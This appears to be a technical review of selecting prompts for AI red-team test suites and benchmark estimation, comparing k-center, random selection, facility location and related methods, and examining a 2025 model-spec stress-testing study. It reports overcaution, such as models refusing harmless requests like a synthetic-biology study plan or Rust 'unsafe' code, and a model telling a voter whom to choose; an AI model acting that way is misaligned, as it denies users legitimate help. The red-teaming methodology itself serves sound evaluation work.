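| Random, with stronger regularization | Munjal and colleagues | 54.6% |

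The seven-point gap between k-center and random selection is too wide to be due to chance, so differences in training more likely explain why others did not find it. Regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training images too closely, raised random selection's score almost to k-center's 2018 score. On CIFAR-10, a regularized network with 20% of the images labelled reached 86.2% accuracy, while an ordinary network with twice as many labels (40%) reached 82.6%.

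Small changes in training could also remove k-center's lead. Munjal and colleagues trained a different network, ResNet-18, on k-center's CIFAR-10 selections. With one common optimizer and 30% of the images labelled, k-center led random selection by 78.8% to 77.3% in accuracy. With another optimizer, both methods did better and the lead disappeared (84.0% against 84.1%).

### Small budgets

The 2018 experiments used thousands of labels. *Active Learning on a Budget* (Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall, 2022) tested the same kind of method with one to ten labels per class in each round. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, k-center and the other established methods did no better than random selection, and sometimes worse. The paper's own method, TypiClust, which divides the pool into clusters and picks the image in the most crowded part of each, beat them all by a wide margin.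 Picking a random image from each cluster did worse than TypiClust, as did picking images from crowded parts of the pool without clustering, so both steps contributed.

Their explanation uses a pool with an easy region and a hard one. Let p be the easy region's share of the pool, and let m₁ and m₂ be the numbers of labels in the easy and hard regions. In their example, the total error is

$$E = p\,e^{-m_1} + (1-p)\,e^{-\alpha m_2},$$

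where a small α means that the hard region takes many labels to learn. With p = 0.8 and α = 0.1, labels initially reduce the error 40 times as fast in the easy region. Each one makes the next less useful, and after about five random labels, extra ones help more in the hard region. Real tasks switch much later, at a point that nobody can yet predict well. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) found the transition fairly short, so a labeller can usually commit to typical examples or to unusual ones instead of mixing them.

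*Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* has a direct comparison on CIFAR-10 between k-center and ProbCover, which fixes a radius and covers as many images as it can:

| Labels | Source of the distances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen, no starting set | network trained without labels | ProbCover beat k-center |
| 1,000 random, then 1,000 chosen | classifier in training | only ProbCover clearly beat random |
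| 5,000 random, then 5,000 chosen | classifier in training | k-center beat random, ProbCover did worst |

The last row matches the result of Sener and Savarese but conflicts with that of Munjal and colleagues, so k-center's advantage at large budgets remains uncertain. Its weakness at small budgets is easier to explain. A few balls can cover every point only if they are large, and the farthest points then determine where the balls go. In an illustration with 600 points, all of k-center's first five picks were outliers for this reason.

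Newer low-budget methods avoid this by choosing a subset that resembles the whole pool. In *Low-Budget Active Learning through Entropic Optimal Transport*, Hajal, Besançon and Malick (2026) choose images by minimizing a measure of the effort needed to turn their distribution into the pool's. They report better results than leading heuristics on standard image benchmarks and medical datasets.

Whether a budget is small depends on the task. In *BioDCASE* (2026), a challenge on labelling animal sounds, k-center was the best of four baselines, with an average score of 0.460 over the learning curve against 0.390 for random selection. The budget was 500 labels for each of four datasets, chosen in batches of 50. This was large for the task, because the organizers had set it near the point where more labels stopped helping.

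A suite of 300 prompts for a model with 50 kinds of failure has six prompts per kind, well within the range where Hacohen and colleagues found that k-center performed poorly. Part of their explanation does not apply to testing, since a finished model has nothing to learn from easy prompts. But k-center still chooses isolated points first, so if the pool contains 200 scattered lines of corrupted text, those lines could fill most of the suite. A tester who cleans the pool and reads the first few dozen picks would catch the problem before paying for any answers.

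### Questions that models cannot learn

Outliers can also come in large groups. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, studied models that answer questions about pictures. They tried eight selection strategies, including random selection and three forms of k-center, which measured distances between the questions, the pictures, or both together. Across five models and four datasets, with pools of 4,000 to 900,000 questions, no strategy consistently beat random selection. (K-center was too slow to run with the largest model.)

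Karamcheti and colleagues then trained models on the full pools and recorded each model's confidence in the correct answer during training. For 25% to 30% of the questions, confidence stayed low throughout. Many of these questions required reading text in the picture or knowing something the picture did not show. They argue that k-center kept choosing these questions because they looked different from the labelled ones, and labelling more did not help the models represent them properly. When the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly such questions, active-learning methods needed only a half to a third as many labels as random selection to do equally well.

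The same evidence is encouraging for testers, because a test suite should find clusters of questions that a model never learns to answer, even though labeling them for training is a waste. K-center's tendency to pick outliers can therefore help testing even when it hurts training, provided that the outliers are real requests and not damaged text.

### Training data for language models

K-center has had some success with models that process language. *TableNet* (2026) used it to choose pictures of tables for fine-tuning Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that handles both images and text. K-center beat random selection and two methods that favour difficult examples, and reached similar performance with at least 50% fewer examples. The task suits a method based on distance, because tables differ in visible ways, such as colours, merged cells and the number of rows, and the distances came from the model's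 own image features.

*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested five ways of choosing fine-tuning examples for language models by difficulty, and random selection was often the best method. Half of the data usually gave nearly the same accuracy as all of it. The study is evidence against choosing by difficulty, but it doesn't test k-center. *AMPO* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2025) doesn't test k-center either, although one of its methods has "coreset" in its name. That method groups a model's answers to a prompt with k-means and takes the worst-rated answer from each group as an example of what to avoid.

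The features used to compare examples can matter more than the selection rule. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) tested the two separately when choosing instructions to train a language model for a particular task. The researchers represented each instruction in several ways and measured its similarity to a few examples of the task. This similarity consistently predicted performance only when the representations were based on gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model. No selection rule was best in every case. In the image experiments, ProbCover's accuracy also fell sharply when it compared raw pixels instead of learned features.

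A red-teamer usually has a general-purpose text embedding that isn't fitted to the failures of the model under test. A tester who can only send prompts and read answers cannot use the model's gradients. The tester can still try several embeddings on a small set of known failures and keep one that separates those failures from harmless prompts, although it may not suit new kinds of failure.

### Training accuracy and finding failures

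Higher accuracy after training does not show that a selection would find more failures, because a labelled image can improve the network, while a test prompt leaves the model unchanged. The experiments also measure average accuracy, which rare cases barely affect. If k-center finds a kind of image that makes up 0.1% of the test set and random selection misses it, learning that kind perfectly can raise accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Accuracy in Munjal and colleagues' runs varied by 1 to 2.5 points, so training experiments could easily miss an advantage in finding rare failures, which is the advantage that matters most to a tester.

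In *Cold PAWS*, Mannix and Bondell (2023) measured how often a selection included at least one image from every class, which is closer to what a tester wants to know. They used four image datasets, budgets of up to 100 images, and 20 runs for each combination. Averaged over datasets and budgets, greedy k-center found every class in 68% of runs and random selection in 67%. K-medoids, a form of k-median that selects real images, did so in 75% to 90%, depending on how the researchers represented the images and measured distance. A clustering method of this type did worse than k-center in a 2018 experiment, but there it added images to a random starting set that probably already covered the crowded areas.

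These results give little support for using k-center to cover known categories when only a few examples can be chosen. They are less informative about rare failures, because two of the four datasets have equally common classes and, in theory, k-center helps most when a rare class lies far from everything else.

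## Experiments on estimating a model's scores from fewer prompts

Testers often want both a list of failures and an overall score, such as how often the model would behave badly across the whole pool. Several groups have checked whether a small set of prompts gives a model the same score as the full set. These experiments are closer to a tester's work than the training experiments, because they use finished models. K-center usually estimated the score less accurately than random selection, because it overrepresents isolated prompts.

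### The comparison on 35 benchmarks

The largest comparison, by Yao and colleagues, covers 35 benchmarks and 18 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics, coding, following instructions, and agentic tool use (calling outside software to finish a task). About 4% of the results were missing, so the researchers used a statistical model to predict them.

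They split the models into three groups of six. In each of three rounds, they used two groups to tune the selection methods and the third to measure the error, so each model was treated as new once.

To estimate a model's score from a selection, they averaged its results on the selected prompts from each benchmark, and then averaged the benchmarks with equal weight. Benchmarks with no selected prompts dropped out. If s is a model's true score, ŝ the estimate and M the number of models, the overall error is

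$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|\hat{s}_m - s_m|}{s_m}.$$

The per-capability error applies the same formula to each of the five capabilities and averages the results. It reveals mistakes that cancel out in the overall score. Suppose a model scores 60% in both mathematics and coding, and the estimates from the selected prompts are 72% and 48%. The estimated average is still correct at 60%, but the per-capability error is 0.2.

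The table gives the overall error first and the per-capability error second.

| Selection method | 80 prompts | 120 prompts | 160 prompts | 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-center | 0.139 / 0.290 | 0.142 / 0.241 | 0.123 / 0.183 | 0.106 / 0.150 |
| Random | 0.084 / 0.213 | 0.091 / 0.179 | 0.083 / 0.175 | 0.079 / 0.174 |
| K-means, nearest prompts | 0.080 / 0.254 | 0.089 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.180 | 0.061 / 0.141 |
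| Facility location | 0.050 / 0.141 | 0.059 / 0.139 | 0.055 / 0.127 | 0.053 / 0.113 |

All the methods except random selection used text embeddings here. For a model with a true score of 60%, k-center's overall error of 0.139 is about eight percentage points, compared with five for random selection and three for facility location. K-center beat random selection only on per-capability error at 200 prompts (0.150 against 0.174), and that gap is about the size of the standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

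K-center selection did worse than random selection, even though the scoring rule put random selection at a disadvantage. The benchmarks MMLU, MMLU-Pro and AIME 2024 count equally in the score, but a uniform draw of 80 prompts would represent them very unevenly. It would contain about 34 prompts from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which are large knowledge benchmarks, and would have only a 4% chance of including any of the 30 mathematics problems in AIME 2024.

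Yao and colleagues improved facility location by setting the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, which stopped the selection from concentrating on one benchmark, and by tuning how many similarities to keep. Facility location still beat random selection comfortably without the zeroed similarities, so zeroing them does not explain its whole lead.

Choosing varied prompts did not always give an accurate score. The researchers also tried determinantal point processes, which favour prompts whose embeddings point in different directions. One version came second to facility location, but another had about twice the per-capability error of random selection. Choosing the hardest prompts was the worst method, with errors near 0.69, because it makes every model look bad.

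### How a spread-out suite distorts an average

If a model fails only on the prompt at 20 in the pool of eight prompts on a line, its true failure rate is one in eight. Greedy k-center selects the prompts at 0, 10 and 20, so the failure rate estimated from its suite is one in three.

A tester can correct this by weighting each center by the number of prompts it represents, so the centers at 0, 10 and 20 get weights of 5, 2 and 1.

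The correction works only if each center behaves like the prompts around it:

| The only prompt that fails | True rate | Unweighted estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 5/8 |

If the model fails only on the prompt at 4, nobody tests the failing prompt, so both estimates are zero. If it fails only on the prompt at 0, weighting makes the estimate worse, because one failure then counts for five prompts.

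In general, let n be the size of the pool, n_c the number of prompts that center c stands for, f(c) the center's failure score, and f̄_c the average failure score of its group. If F is the true failure rate, the error of the unweighted estimate is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c} f(c) - F = \sum_{c}\left(\frac{1}{k}-\frac{n_c}{n}\right) f(c) + \sum_{c}\frac{n_c}{n}\left(f(c)-\bar{f}_c\right).$$

Weighting removes the first sum, which comes from the wrong proportions, but not the second, which comes from differences between the centers and their groups. Greedy k-center is especially prone to the second error because it tends to pick prompts at the edges of groups, and these prompts may be unusual.

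One remedy is to keep the groups but test a randomly drawn prompt from each. If a single prompt in the group of five fails, it has a one in five chance of being drawn and would then contribute 5/8 to the estimate. Its average contribution is therefore 1/8, which matches its share of the eight prompts, so the estimate is right on average wherever the failures are. However, the covering guarantee is weaker, because the drawn prompt can be up to twice the covering radius from another member of its group.

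The estimate from any single draw can still be far off, particularly when some groups are much larger than others. If one center represents 30,000 prompts out of 300,000, its result alone can move the weighted failure rate by ten percentage points. A tester can reduce this error by drawing more prompts from the largest groups and splitting each group's weight among the prompts drawn from it.

### Error that barely shrinks with more questions

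In *CoT-Core*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared k-center with random selection on four benchmarks. They selected between 1% and 20% of the questions and measured the error on 100 models they had not used in the selection. The table shows the average error in percentage points, with k-center first and random selection second.

| Benchmark | 1% of questions | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
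| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.8 / 8.9 | 3.5 / 3.8 | 2.8 / 2.5 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 4.8 / 3.3 | 5.3 / 1.5 | 3.9 / 1.0 | 3.2 / 0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 3.7 / 3.1 | 4.3 / 1.3 | 3.3 / 0.9 | 2.7 / 0.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | not measured | 12.3 / 12.5 | 8.2 / 8.0 | 5.7 / 5.4 |

On MMLU, the error of random selection fell by four fifths as the sample grew from 1% to 20%, while k-center's error fell by only a third. A larger sample averages out random error but doesn't correct a skew in how the questions were selected. With 5% of MMLU, about 700 questions, k-center's estimate was still off by more than five points.

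K-center did not make score estimates worse on GSM8K at small budgets. GSM8K's questions are all school word problems, so giving extra weight to the unusual ones may matter less than it does on a benchmark with 57 subjects. The samples were also tiny (1% of GSM8K is about 13 questions), and at that size chance differences between samples can outweigh any skew.

K-center hardly affected the order of the models. With 5% of MMLU, the similarity between the estimated ranking and the true one (1 means identical) was 0.987 for k-center and 0.988 for random selection. A selection that makes all models look worse by about the same amount doesn't change their order. A developer may be able to tolerate such a skew when checking which of two versions is safer, but not when checking a promise to keep failures below 1%.

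Other models' past results can correct part of the skew. Pan and colleagues also used an estimator that draws on the earlier answers of 25 models to predict how a new model would do on the untested questions. With 5% of MMLU-Pro, the estimator reduced k-center's error from 4.3 points to 1.5, compared with 1.0 for random selection with the same estimator.

The proposed method embeds each question together with a small language model's step-by-step reasoning about it, then selects questions with k-means. With 20% of MMLU, k-means had an error of 2.5 points on the question text alone and 0.6 points with the reasoning added. Random selection also had an error of 0.6. With 5% of MMLU, k-means with the reasoning was slightly better than random selection, with an error of 1.2 points against 1.5.

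Two physics problems about decaying particles show why the reasoning helps. One describes a bubble chamber and the other a spherical detector, so their wording has little in common and their embeddings were 0.55 apart. Both need the same calculation, and adding the reasoning cut the distance to 0.21. Two questions about a spotted star shared their vocabulary but needed different physics, and adding the reasoning raised their distance from 0.20 to 0.39.

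A red-teamer could try the same with a small model's answers to the candidate prompts, so that requests calling for similar behaviour end up close together. On MMLU-Pro, answers from a model with one billion parameters worked about as well as answers from one with 72 billion. The small model would still have to answer all 300,000 candidates, but nobody would have to judge the answers.

### Better rankings with worse scores

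A selected suite can rank models more accurately than a random one but estimate their scores less accurately. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, looked for ways to choose which translations to send to human judges. They used nine language pairs from the 2023 round of WMT, an annual machine-translation contest, and selected between 5% and 50% of the texts. For each pair of systems, their main measure, soft pairwise accuracy, compares the confidence that one system is better based on the selected texts with the confidence based on the full set. It is 100% when the two match for every pair.

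Random selection had a ranking accuracy of 91.6%. Choosing texts on which the systems produced the most varied translations raised this to 93.0%, and matched random selection's accuracy with 77% as much data. The average error in the systems' scores was 0.008 for random selection and 0.036 for the texts with varied translations. All five of Zouhar and colleagues' main methods ranked the systems more accurately than random selection, but had three to seven times the error in the scores. They expected the larger errors, because any sample that favours certain kinds of text shifts the average.

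The experiments did not include k-center, but they included k-means on the source texts, which also selects texts that are spread out. K-means scored 92.3% without weights and 91.5% when each text was weighted by the size of its group. Weights restore the proportions, but they also make the result depend heavily on the few texts that represent large groups, which may be why the ranking got worse. Weighting therefore helps correct a failure rate, but a tester who only wants to compare models may be better off without it.

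Zouhar and colleagues also warn against using one of the models being compared to help choose difficult items, because the selected items will be hard for that model but not necessarily for the others. Red-team collections often begin as successful attacks on one model, so the same unfairness could make that model look less safe than the others.

### Choosing prompts by how models respond

A tester who runs K-center on text embeddings assumes that varied prompts will bring out varied behaviour. If other models have already answered the prompts, the tester can look at their behaviour directly. In *DISCO*, Rubinstein, Raible and colleagues (2025) argue that the questions need not be varied, and that the best ones are those on which existing models disagree most.

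Their disagreement score applies to multiple-choice questions. For each answer option, it takes the highest probability that any model assigns to that option, then averages these values over the options. With four options, the score is 1/4 if every model assigns probability 1 to the same option, and 1 if each option gets probability 1 from at least one model.

A model's accuracy on the most disputed questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on all of them. The researchers therefore trained a predictor on older models, for which they had full results, to turn answers to the chosen questions into an estimate of the full score. They then tested it on newer models. With 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the results were:

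| Questions | How the score is estimated | Average error (points) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | plain average | 3.45 | 0.916 |
| Random | trained predictor | 1.81 | 0.933 |
| Most disputed | trained predictor | 1.07 | 0.987 |

The predictor, which also works with random questions, accounted for about two thirds of the reduction in error. Choosing disputed questions accounted for the rest, and for most of the improvement in ranking.

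The method needs many earlier models. With 382 of them, the rank correlation was 0.987, but with 30 it was 0.844, lower than for a plain average over random questions. Yao and colleagues had the same problem with 18 models. They built a second set of embeddings from the models' results, which placed prompts close together if the same models succeeded on them. When they rebuilt these embeddings from a different group of models, the similarities between prompts often changed a lot. In one benchmark, the correlation between the two versions was only 0.30.

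The better kind of embedding depended on the selection rule. At 80 prompts, k-center's overall error was lower with embeddings built from results (0.112) than with text embeddings (0.139), while facility location's was lower with text (0.050) than with results (0.141). In a separate test, Yao and colleagues used the scores of thousands of models on MMLU's 57 subjects. Facility location used these scores to pick four subjects that predicted new models' results on the others with an R² of about 0.92 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average).

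These results are consistent if selecting prompts by models' responses works better once hundreds of models have answered every prompt, and selecting by text is safer before that. Collecting responses from 100 models on a new pool of 300,000 prompts would take 30 million answers, which makes sense only if many people will reuse the pool for a long time. *DISCO* also requires fixed answer options with known probabilities, but most red-team prompts ask for free text.

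Other recent methods also depend on earlier results. *BayesAME* (2026) uses the full scores of reference models and can set the number of questions automatically. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) includes a method that picks mostly questions of medium difficulty instead of a representative mix. This suits comparisons between models, because a question that every model gets right can't distinguish them.

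### From capability scores to failure rates

Nearly all of this evidence concerns capability, and an error that is small for a capability score can be too large for a failure rate. A relative error of 0.05 is three points on a mathematics score of 60%. For a model that answers 97% of prompts safely, it is almost five points, which is more than the model's 3% failure rate. Random selection also estimates rare failures poorly. If a model fails on 1% of the pool, an estimate from 200 random prompts has a standard error of 0.7 points, and 13% of such samples contain no failures.

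The average over a red-team pool is also less clearly worth reproducing. *TRACE* (2026) drew its test set from more than 200,000 prompts by taking 1% at random from each of 20 groups, mostly defined by risk category and language. The resulting 1,993 prompts keep the pool's proportions, so a plain average over them gives a fair estimate for the pool. But many of the unsafe prompts come from a dataset whose makers applied ten attack strategies to each request. If they had applied twenty, the failure rate over the pool could have changed even though the model stayed the same.

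A k-center suite is less sensitive to such choices, because near-copies of a prompt hardly affect which prompts are far apart. To estimate a failure rate for ordinary use, the tester can base the weights on user traffic instead of the pool. The tester embeds a random sample of real prompts and weights each center by the number of sampled prompts nearest to it. This needs no further answers from the model, but it still relies on the model responding to each center much as it does to the prompts near it.

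Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent experiment on safety prompts in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, using six safety benchmarks and 29 to 82 models per benchmark. They measured how well a selection of prompts reproduced the ranking of ten held-out models, rather than the models' failure rates, and they did not test k-center.

Their main method chooses the next prompt for each model on the basis of its answers so far. It gives the model a safety level θ, and each prompt a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which describes how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The probability P of a safe answer and the information I that the prompt provides are

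$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}, \qquad I = a^2 P(1-P).$$

The method picks the prompt with the most information. The table compares its rank correlation with that of random selection.

| Benchmark | Prompts used | Chosen by information | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
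| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | about 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The method's clear advantage on the first three benchmarks did not last. With 38 prompts from AIR-Bench, random selection reached 0.93 and the information rule 0.94. Random selection did slightly better on HarmBench and much better on SafetyBench, although the information rule was ahead on SafetyBench with very few prompts.

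The formula also shows why a good ranking method can be bad at finding rare failures. For a given discrimination, a prompt is most informative when the model has an even chance of answering it safely. A prompt with a 1% chance of an unsafe answer provides about a twenty-fifth as much information, so the method tends to leave it out.

To build suites that stay the same for every model, Spagliardi and colleagues first discarded the prompts whose results varied least between models. With at most 82 models, their threshold removes exactly the prompts on which all the models behaved alike. These prompts cannot help rank those models. But if a new model fails on a prompt that every earlier model handled safely, the suite will miss the failure, however different that prompt is from the rest of the pool.

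## The 2025 study that built a behaviour test set with k-center

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, also looked for prompts that models answer differently, and used k-center to choose among them. They were testing model specifications, the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should behave. They wanted questions that bring two of a specification's principles into conflict, such as assuming good intentions and avoiding harm, because a model that has to choose between them may reveal a gap in the document.

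### Building and scoring the pool

To build the pool, Zhang and colleagues drew 150,000 pairs of values from a list of 3,307 that earlier research at Anthropic had extracted from conversations with its Claude models. For each pair, a language model wrote a user's question that an assistant could answer only by trading one value against the other. A model also rewrote questions to lean strongly towards one value or the other. Together, three models produced over 410,000 scenarios this way.

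One scenario, for example, is about whether an internet company with customers in rich cities and poor rural areas should charge the poor areas less, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. Claude Opus 4 argued for lower prices on grounds of equity, while GPT-4.1 emphasized profit.

Twelve models answered the questions: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. For each of the two values in a scenario, a model wrote seven possible ways to respond, from extreme opposition to the value (0) to extreme support (6). A judge model then placed every answer on both scales. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the models' scores. A few made-up cases show how this measure behaves with twelve scores:

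| Scores on one value | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| six models at 0, six at 6 | 3.0 |
| eleven models at 6, one at 0 | 1.7 |
| six models at 2, six at 4 | 1.0 |
| eleven models at 3, one at 6 | 0.8 |
| all twelve at 0 | 0 |

A scenario scores highest when half the models behave terribly and half behave well. If one model behaves terribly and the other eleven behave well, it scores little more than half the maximum. If all twelve behave equally badly, it scores zero.

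### K-center weighted by disagreement

Zhang and colleagues embedded the questions with a Gemini embedding model. They chose k-center over k-means and facility location because those two methods tend to skip outlying scenarios. They weighted the distances by disagreement to keep the most divisive scenario from any group of similar ones.

If w_p is the disagreement score of scenario p, weighted k-center chooses the set of centers C that minimizes

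$$\max_{p \in P} \; w_p \min_{c \in C} \delta(p, c).$$

A scenario with a high score therefore needs a center close by, while one with a low score can be far from any center.

For this step they used an algorithm from Wang and Cheng (1990), *A heuristic algorithm for the k-center problem with vertex weight*, which always takes the item with the largest weight next. Given a fixed threshold t, the algorithm keeps the scenario with the highest disagreement score, then drops every scenario whose score times its distance to the one just kept is at most t. It repeats this with the scenarios that remain.

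Suppose the eight prompts on a line have the scores below, and t is 2.

| Prompt at | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Score × distance to 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 7 | 4 | 1.7 |

The method first keeps the prompt at 3. Only the prompts at 10 and 11 have products above 2, so it drops the rest. It then keeps the prompt at 10, which has the higher score of the two, and drops the one at 11.

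The weighted selection drops the prompt at 20, although it is 17 away from the first pick and 10 away from the second. The same threshold would have kept it without the weights. Weighting therefore works against the reason for choosing k-center, because it keeps an outlying scenario only if the models disagree about it, and it first drops isolated prompts on which every model fails in the same way.

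Wang and Cheng proved that their algorithm's largest weighted distance is at most twice the best possible. The argument resembles the one for ordinary greedy k-center. Suppose some rival selection of k centers achieves a weighted radius of R, and run the method with t = 2R. Take any two prompts that it keeps, u first and v later, so that w_u is at least w_v. If both had the same nearest center c in the rival selection, then

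$$w_v\,\delta(u,v) \le w_v\,\delta(u,c) + w_v\,\delta(c,v) \le w_u\,\delta(u,c) + w_v\,\delta(v,c) \le 2R,$$

and the method would have dropped v on keeping u. Every prompt it keeps must therefore have a different center in the rival selection, so it keeps at most k. The factor of two holds for any weights, whereas the weighted method of Dyer and Frieze guarantees only a factor of three when the weights differ widely.

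(The formulas printed in the study do not express the standard objective. They ask for the largest covering radius instead of the smallest, which with three picks from the eight prompts would mean choosing 0, 1 and 2. The weighted formula also uses the score of the selected scenario where it should use the score of the one being covered. The accompanying description and the algorithms are the standard ones, so these are probably slips of notation.)

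### Choosing a distance at which to stop

Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary greedy k-center until the next pick would have been within 0.4 of an earlier one, instead of fixing the number of scenarios in advance. This selected about 300,000 scenarios. For the weighted version, they set the threshold at 0.8.

The researchers based the 0.4 figure on examples of question pairs at various distances. In the example at 0.4, two parents each ask whether to take a start-up job that would mean working 70 to 80 hours a week and missing much of their children's early years. The researchers judged that questions this far apart usually share a topic but can still bring out different behaviour. However, the examples mistakenly list the same two questions about race and crime statistics under both 0.5 and 0.3, when a pair can have only one distance.

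A threshold of 0.4 still leaves nearly three quarters of the scenarios in this pool, an average of two for every pair of values, so many of those left are probably versions of the same situation. Greedy k-center also has no speed advantage at this scale, since choosing 300,000 centers from 410,000 scenarios takes on the order of 100 billion distance measurements, about as many as measuring every pair.

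A tester with a budget of 300 prompts cannot come close to this level of detail. The 300,000 remaining prompts are all at least 0.4 apart, so covering the pool at a radius just under 0.2 would take at least 300,000 prompts.

If questions 0.4 apart can bring out different behaviour, a discarded question 0.35 from its center might do so too, so the selection can't guarantee that the test set covers every behaviour. Someone could check this with the twelve models' answers by comparing each model's scores on the discarded scenarios with its scores on their nearest centers, and counting how often its behaviour changed.

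The weighted threshold is harder to interpret. If it applies to distance multiplied by disagreement, a scenario with a disagreement score of 2 is kept unless it is within 0.4 of one already kept, while a scenario with a score of 1 must be more than 0.8 away. Embeddings of length one are at most 2 apart, so after the first scenario, the method cannot keep any scenario with a score of 0.4 or less, however unusual it is.

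### What the test set found

In more than 220,000 scenarios, at least two models behaved differently. In over 70,000, the differences were much larger, with some models favouring a value that others opposed. The set with high disagreement across all the models contains 43,960 scenarios.

Zhang and colleagues then checked the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec. A judge model received the whole document, a question and one answer, and labelled the answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Either of the last two verdicts counted as a flag. The judge flagged all five answers in 5.1% of scenarios with high disagreement among the models and 1.1% of random scenarios. The ratio is 4.6, slightly below the range of 5 to 13 times in the researchers' summary.

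Choosing scenarios with varied answers does not by itself explain this increase. If five models try different approaches, one might expect at least one to comply with the specification. When none does, the specification may leave no acceptable answer. For example, a user may ask for risky information that has legitimate research uses. Refusing goes against the instruction to assume good intentions, while answering goes against the safety rules. A red-teamer who counted every flagged answer as a model's fault would sometimes be blaming the model for a problem in the specification.

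The test set also exposed more familiar failures. Some models told an undecided voter which presidential candidate to choose. Others refused harmless requests, such as a study plan for synthetic biology. Several larger models refused to write code using a standard feature of the Rust programming language called "unsafe", while smaller versions treated the request as harmless.

The compliance figures depend on judges that often disagreed. In a sample of 5,000 answers, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Any two judges gave the same verdict on an average of 72.3% of the answers. Judges who flagged answers at random, at the average rate of 40%, would agree 52% of the time. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the judges covered:

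$$\kappa = \frac{0.723 - 0.520}{1 - 0.520} \approx 0.42.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judges often interpreted the rules differently. For example, one model declined a user's request to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the refusal as reasonable concern for the user's interests, but Claude Sonnet 4 rated it a violation because the Model Spec lets users transform their own material.

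The test set has since helped predict behaviour, at least in some models. In *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, an interim write-up on the Alignment Forum, Tim used the 43,960 questions to rank each model's values. He fitted the rankings on 90% of the questions and used them to predict which of two values a model would favour on the rest. Accuracy ranged from 62.4% for o4-mini to 88.1% for Grok 4, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures may be too high if different versions of a scenario ended up on both sides of the split.

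Tim also tested four of the more predictable models in longer conversations, using twenty pairs of values, and the results mostly matched the rankings. Refusals were harder to predict, and rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's preferred values generally did not make it more willing to answer.

### What k-center contributed

The higher rate of flagged answers comes from filtering by disagreement, so it is not evidence for k-center. Zhang and colleagues compared divisive scenarios with random ones, but did not try another rule for choosing among the divisive ones. Measuring k-center's contribution would require drawing equally large sets from the same divisive scenarios with k-center, facility location and random selection, then counting the distinct failures in each set.

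The range of topics in the final set doesn't show that k-center improved coverage. The 43,960 questions include 3,302 of the original 3,307 values, but each value appeared in about 91 of the sampled pairs, so a random draw of the same size would almost certainly have included nearly all of them too.

The selection did not save any queries to the twelve models either. Weighting by disagreement requires a score for every scenario in the pool, so the twelve models had to give nearly five million answers before the selection could begin. K-center reduced later work, such as reading answers and checking compliance. To save queries, a tester would have to calculate disagreement from older models' answers, as Rubinstein and colleagues did, and rely on the new model failing where the older ones disagreed.

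A disagreement filter misses failures that all the models share, however many models it uses. In one example from the study, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The refusals conflicted with the Model Spec's instruction that no topic is off limits, but the filter would have dropped the question because all the models responded the same way.

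Models may also disagree for reasons other than the specification. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in training data and methods affect the answers too. They mostly used Claude models to score values and disagreement, which may have biased the scores.

### What the pool left out

Questions about truly dangerous biology and chemistry were under-represented because safety measures in the generating models blocked many of the requests to write them. No selection method can restore questions that are missing from the pool. The covering radius depends only on what is in the pool, so a suite could cover the pool closely and still contain nothing about making a biological weapon.

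Claude Opus 4 had an additional safety filter for biology that also blocked harmless academic questions. Other models answered these questions, so disagreement was high and the weighting favoured such questions. The resulting set could include many biology questions but few of the requests that the safety measures are meant to stop, and a count of topics may not reveal this gap.

The list of values also leans towards those that Claude expresses often, because it came from Claude's conversations. Some of the labels overlap. When Tim asked a language model to merge only the very similar ones, 3,302 became 2,940. The 3,307 values can form about 5.5 million pairs, so the 150,000 pairs that the researchers drew cover less than 3% of the possible conflicts.

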